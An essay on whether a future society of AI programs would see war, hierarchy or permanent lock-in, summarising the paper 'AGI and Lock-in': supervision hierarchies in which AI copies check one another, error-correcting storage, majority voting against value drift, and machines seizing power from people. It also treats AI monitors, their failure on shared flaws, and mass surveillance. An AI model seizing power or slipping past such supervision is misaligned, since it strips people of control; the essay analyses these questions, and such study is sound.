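Suppose 100 programs with equal forces all follow a code that requires them to resist any program that attacks another. A lone attacker faces 99 opponents, none of which needs a commander. Boehm's foragers deal with a would-be chief in much the same way. But the programs must agree on who attacked whom, and each has an incentive to leave the fighting to the others, so the code also has to penalise those that stay out. Even then, 51 programs could unite to defeat the other 49 and rewrite the code.

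Millidge observes that being more powerful than anybody else is very different from being more powerful than everybody else combined. A program with 30% of all military force might be the strongest in the world, but the others could still stop it if they acted together. They could not if it had 60%. To keep any program from gaining that much force, somebody might have to monitor how many copies each program makes. The monitors would need authority, though they could be chosen by lot and serve short terms.

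Overlapping membership could help too. One reader of the LessWrong version complained that people tend to imagine combined minds as feudal, with each part belonging to only one larger part, whereas modern people gain a lot from belonging to many groups at once. If most programs belonged to several groups, two groups close to fighting would often share members who stood to lose from the fight.

Peace under a singleton seems to require a way to decide who the attacker is and enough force to enforce that decision. It doesn't require permanent rulers or lasting inequality of wealth. Peace is also possible without a singleton, since France and Germany are at peace with no world government above them. The danger of a singleton is that any force strong enough to stop every attacker is also strong enough to protect a ruling class. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could reduce some risks while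 making a global, permanent oppressive regime more likely.

### War, policing or repression

Suppose a world authority deletes 10,000 programs. If they had been sabotaging power stations, and a court that could have acquitted them convicted them, this would be policing, though perhaps very harsh. If they had only campaigned for different leaders, it would be repression. If they had held a region for a year despite the authority's attempts to dislodge them, it would be war.

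A singleton could abolish war and still kill on a huge scale, because the force it uses for policing can also be used for repression. Stalin's government caused the deaths of millions of its own citizens in the 1930s, a decade in which the Soviet Union was mostly at peace. A forecast that machines will have no wars should come with a separate forecast of how much force their authorities will use against those they rule. The first forecast could come true because an authority crushed every rebellion before it became a war.

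Some cases would remain unclear. If an authority secretly rewrote its opponents to agree with it, there would be no fighting and no visible victims. I would count this as repression, just as forcibly rewriting a rival's goals counts as destructive force in a war. If every program had freely agreed in advance to such corrections, it might be closer to medical treatment, provided those who had refused could still live as they wished.

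### How lock-in could work

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is the most detailed argument that a society could fix its institutions for millions of years. It defines a feature of society as becoming locked in at a given moment if its long-run form was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. The argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

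An institution first has to preserve its goals. Laws and scriptures do this badly, because nobody can ask a dead lawgiver about a case the text doesn't cover. A stored mind could answer such questions. If the founders wanted future decisions to be democratic, they could train an AI system to understand what they meant by that, and the institution could consult a fresh copy in each new dispute.

The stored mind must also survive damage to its hardware. If each bit has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on any day, a petabyte, or 8,000 trillion bits, would suffer over 100,000 errors a day. If the institution stores five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value each day, an error survives only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day. If the flips are independent, the chance of any error surviving in a billion years is about 1 in 10,000. Keeping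 the copies in different places protects against earthquakes and meteorites, which would otherwise damage all five at once.

Perfect storage doesn't guarantee loyal behaviour, because a working AI system has to learn, and learning may change its values. The institution could frequently reset systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10% chance of drifting in the same wrong direction, the chance of a majority doing so would be only about 3 in 10,000.

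*AGI and Lock-in* describes "hierarchies of supervision" in which reliable systems check others and can block their actions. A society that used this method would have a chain of command even if the goal it protected was equality. The supervisors might have no extra wealth and serve only briefly, but those they supervised could not simply ignore them.

Finally, the institution has to defend itself against rivals. It could have loyal AI systems do the essential work, so that a strike or mutiny by anyone else would not bring it down. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. Loyal systems might so outnumber people that assigning one to watch each person would take only a small share of the economy. Less surveillance might be enough, and the institution could still let people change its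 policies by voting.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that history is weak evidence against lock-in, because machines could remove many of the usual causes of a regime's fall. A world government has no foreign invaders, software need not die of old age, and a loyal army does not join a coup. Removing old age may not matter much, though. The paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if people did not age.

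### What could prevent or undo it

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly claims that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. It assumes that someone solves how to align AI with chosen goals, and that an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. Competition among several powers could prevent any institution from ever gaining that dominance. The paper also leaves aside whether machines that had seized power from people could build stable institutions. Such machines would probably face their own alignment problem whenever they designed successors.

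The paper is more confident about storage and enforcement than about keeping AI systems loyal. Critics have focused on errors of reasoning. Suppose an institution exists to create as much happiness as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for creating a new kind of mind that seems twice as happy. If the argument exploits a flaw that all the systems share, all eleven copies in the earlier example will approve it. Voting corrects independent mistakes but not shared ones. More varied systems would share fewer flaws, but they might disagree more about what the founders meant.

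A very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, including most philosophy. But it is not obvious how it would recognise such reasoning, and new technology often raises philosophical questions. It could also stop all technological progress, which might keep it stable on Earth for millions of years. But it would have to learn to leave before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable in a billion years or two.

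Outside threats could also end a lock-in. The institution might meet a stronger alien civilization, though *AGI and Lock-in* expects any such meeting to be billions of years away, and a locked-in society might survive it if defence is easy. A cyberattack is a nearer danger, since one flaw in a highly centralised system could cause failures all over the world. *AGI and Lock-in* still concludes that, more likely than not, a society could stay stable for a trillion years unless aliens intervene. That seems too confident to me, because nobody has yet shown how to keep one advanced AI system loyal for a year while it learns. The claim about millions of years is easier to accept because an institution willing to stagnate would face far fewer surprises.

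### Why early choices might matter

If lock-in is possible, hierarchy could last for a million years even if it is not inevitable. Imagine two worlds that hand power to the same kind of machines in the same year. The founders of one give permanent posts to a few supervisors, while the founders of the other choose supervisors by lot every month and forbid anyone to serve twice. Both arrangements become locked in. A million years later, a historian in the first world might conclude that every advanced civilization has a ruling class, but she would be generalizing from one case, unable to see the second world, which contradicts her theory.

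War could become locked in too. *AGI and Lock-in* counts it as lock-in if independent groups colonise space in different directions and can never coordinate again. Nobody would have chosen this permanent separation, but no later authority could end it. Whether the groups fought would then depend on distance, defence and what each wanted.

Early choices matter less if competition keeps favouring the same arrangement. If societies with permanent supervisors consistently defeated those that chose supervisors by lot, the founders' decision would affect only how soon permanent supervisors appeared, unless a world that chose by lot had no rivals or could defend itself against them. Early choices also matter less if nearly everyone who thought about the question for long enough would reach the same answer, which the paper treats as a real possibility.

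The decisive choice also need not look decisive when it is made. An institution could make itself stable for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and gradually settle its values as it did so. The founders of the first world might have appointed permanent supervisors just to get through a difficult decade, and those supervisors might then have decided what else to make permanent.
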